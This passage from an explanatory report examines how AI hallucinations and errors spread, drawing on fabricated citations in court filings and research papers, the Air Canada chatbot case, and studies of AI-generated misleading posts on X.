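An invented case is easy to catch because the other side looks it up and finds nothing. Hicks describes errors that are much harder to see, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't make. Suppose people file 1,000 invented cases in a quarter and courts catch 40% of them, which gives 400 recorded errors. A year later, people file 500 invented cases and 500 of the subtler errors in a quarter. If courts still catch 40% of the invented cases but only 10% of the subtler errors, recorded errors drop to 250, although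 people are making as many errors as before.

Courts probably catch more errors than most readers do, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's citations, and nobody has the same reason to check a school essay or an office report.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide better evidence, because researchers can search every reference in a large collection instead of waiting for someone to complain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two such searches, each covering about 2.5 million papers. Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 2,810 biomedical papers contained 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

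The other search, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), estimated that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025. This figure is much higher partly because Zhao and colleagues covered more fields and estimated a total, whereas Topaz and colleagues counted the references they identified as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in fields where researchers seemed to use AI more for writing (a correlation of .44), and in papers by one author or a small team.

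Knowing about language models doesn't stop people from passing on invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all the papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, and found invented references in nearly 300. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, where reviewers accepted more than 100 of them for the main programme or its companion volume. Many of the people who wrote and reviewed these papers study language models for a living.

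These searches miss errors too. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as invented, because they counted only those they could prove. One had a real title and venue but entirely the wrong authors. Invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at the yearly conference that had the most in the field, though they were still rare in absolute terms. None of these counts would include a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain.

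### Why a question about sharing misses copied errors

A lawyer who pastes a citation from an AI answer into a brief thinks of herself as finishing the brief, not as sharing the answer. If a survey showed her the same answer and asked whether she would share it, she could honestly say no. Some people may not think of themselves as using AI at all. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

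People also copy AI answers for different reasons than they share them. In the 2024 experiment, how accurate people thought an answer was had little to do with whether they shared it. But a lawyer can lose money and her reputation over a false citation, so she is unlikely to paste one she doubts. Accuracy ratings may therefore predict copying better than sharing. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, two recorded whether people copied AI text, but in both, researchers set the tasks.

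Copying can also hide from the next reader that an AI wrote the text. Participants in experiments on AI errors usually know that an AI wrote the answer, but a judge sees a lawyer's signature, and a journal reader sees researchers' names and assumes that reviewers have checked the paper. Detection rates from experiments probably overstate how often such readers notice an error, unless they have their own reason to look up the source.

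### Errors that a company gives its customers

AI errors can reach people without anyone deciding to pass them on, as happened with Air Canada's misleading chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. From this case and those of the sanctioned lawyers, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals check AI output, as well as on whether they disclosed that it could be wrong.

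A company's chatbot can spread an error widely without any customer sharing it. If 50,000 people a month ask about refunds and 2% get the same wrong rule, the error reaches 1,000 people a month. Its effect depends on how often the chatbot makes the error and whether customers rely on it, not on whether they intend to share it, so experiments on reliance are a better guide than experiments on sharing. They may still understate the problem, because few of them present the answer as coming from a company that participants already trust.

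### AI-generated posts on social media

Public posts are the easiest to count. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a Community Note that users had rated helpful. They used a language model to identify, from the notes, 6,024 posts (7%) that contained AI-generated material. They compared these with the other misleading posts, with and without controls for factors such as topic, media type and account size.

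| AI-generated posts compared with other misleading posts | Average difference | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Times seen | +40% | +12% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |

Survey participants say whether they would share a post they have just seen, so reposts per view are a fairer comparison than total reposts. After controls, AI-generated posts got 16% more reposts and 12% more views, or only about 3% more reposts per view. Most of the extra reposts therefore came from reaching more people. That reach depends partly on reposts, but also on X's choices about what to show, which a survey leaves out.

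The AI-generated posts also spread further, even though the language model rated 77% of them as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. This agrees with the weak link between accuracy and sharing in the 2024 experiment. Entertainment was the topic of 19% of the AI-generated posts, compared with 10% of the others, so people may have passed many of the AI-generated posts on for fun.

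Chrysidis and colleagues found a similar pattern in posts with pictures or videos published up to January 2026. AI-generated pictures were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of posts with the most engagement as among all the posts they studied, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. The AI-generated pictures and videos drew relatively more likes, whereas pictures and videos with false captions drew relatively more reposts and replies.

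Both teams could study only posts that someone had written a note about. A fake that fools everyone gets no note, so AI-generated posts may look less believable in these data than they are.

Most of the posts were also quite unlike a chatbot's mistakes. About 87% of the AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues identified contained pictures, videos or animations, many of them made to amuse or deceive. About 760 had none, and some of those linked to a fake elsewhere. If someone asked a chatbot about a vaccine, believed a wrong answer and posted it in their own words, the note would probably correct the claim without mentioning AI, and the researchers would have counted the post as ordinary misinformation.
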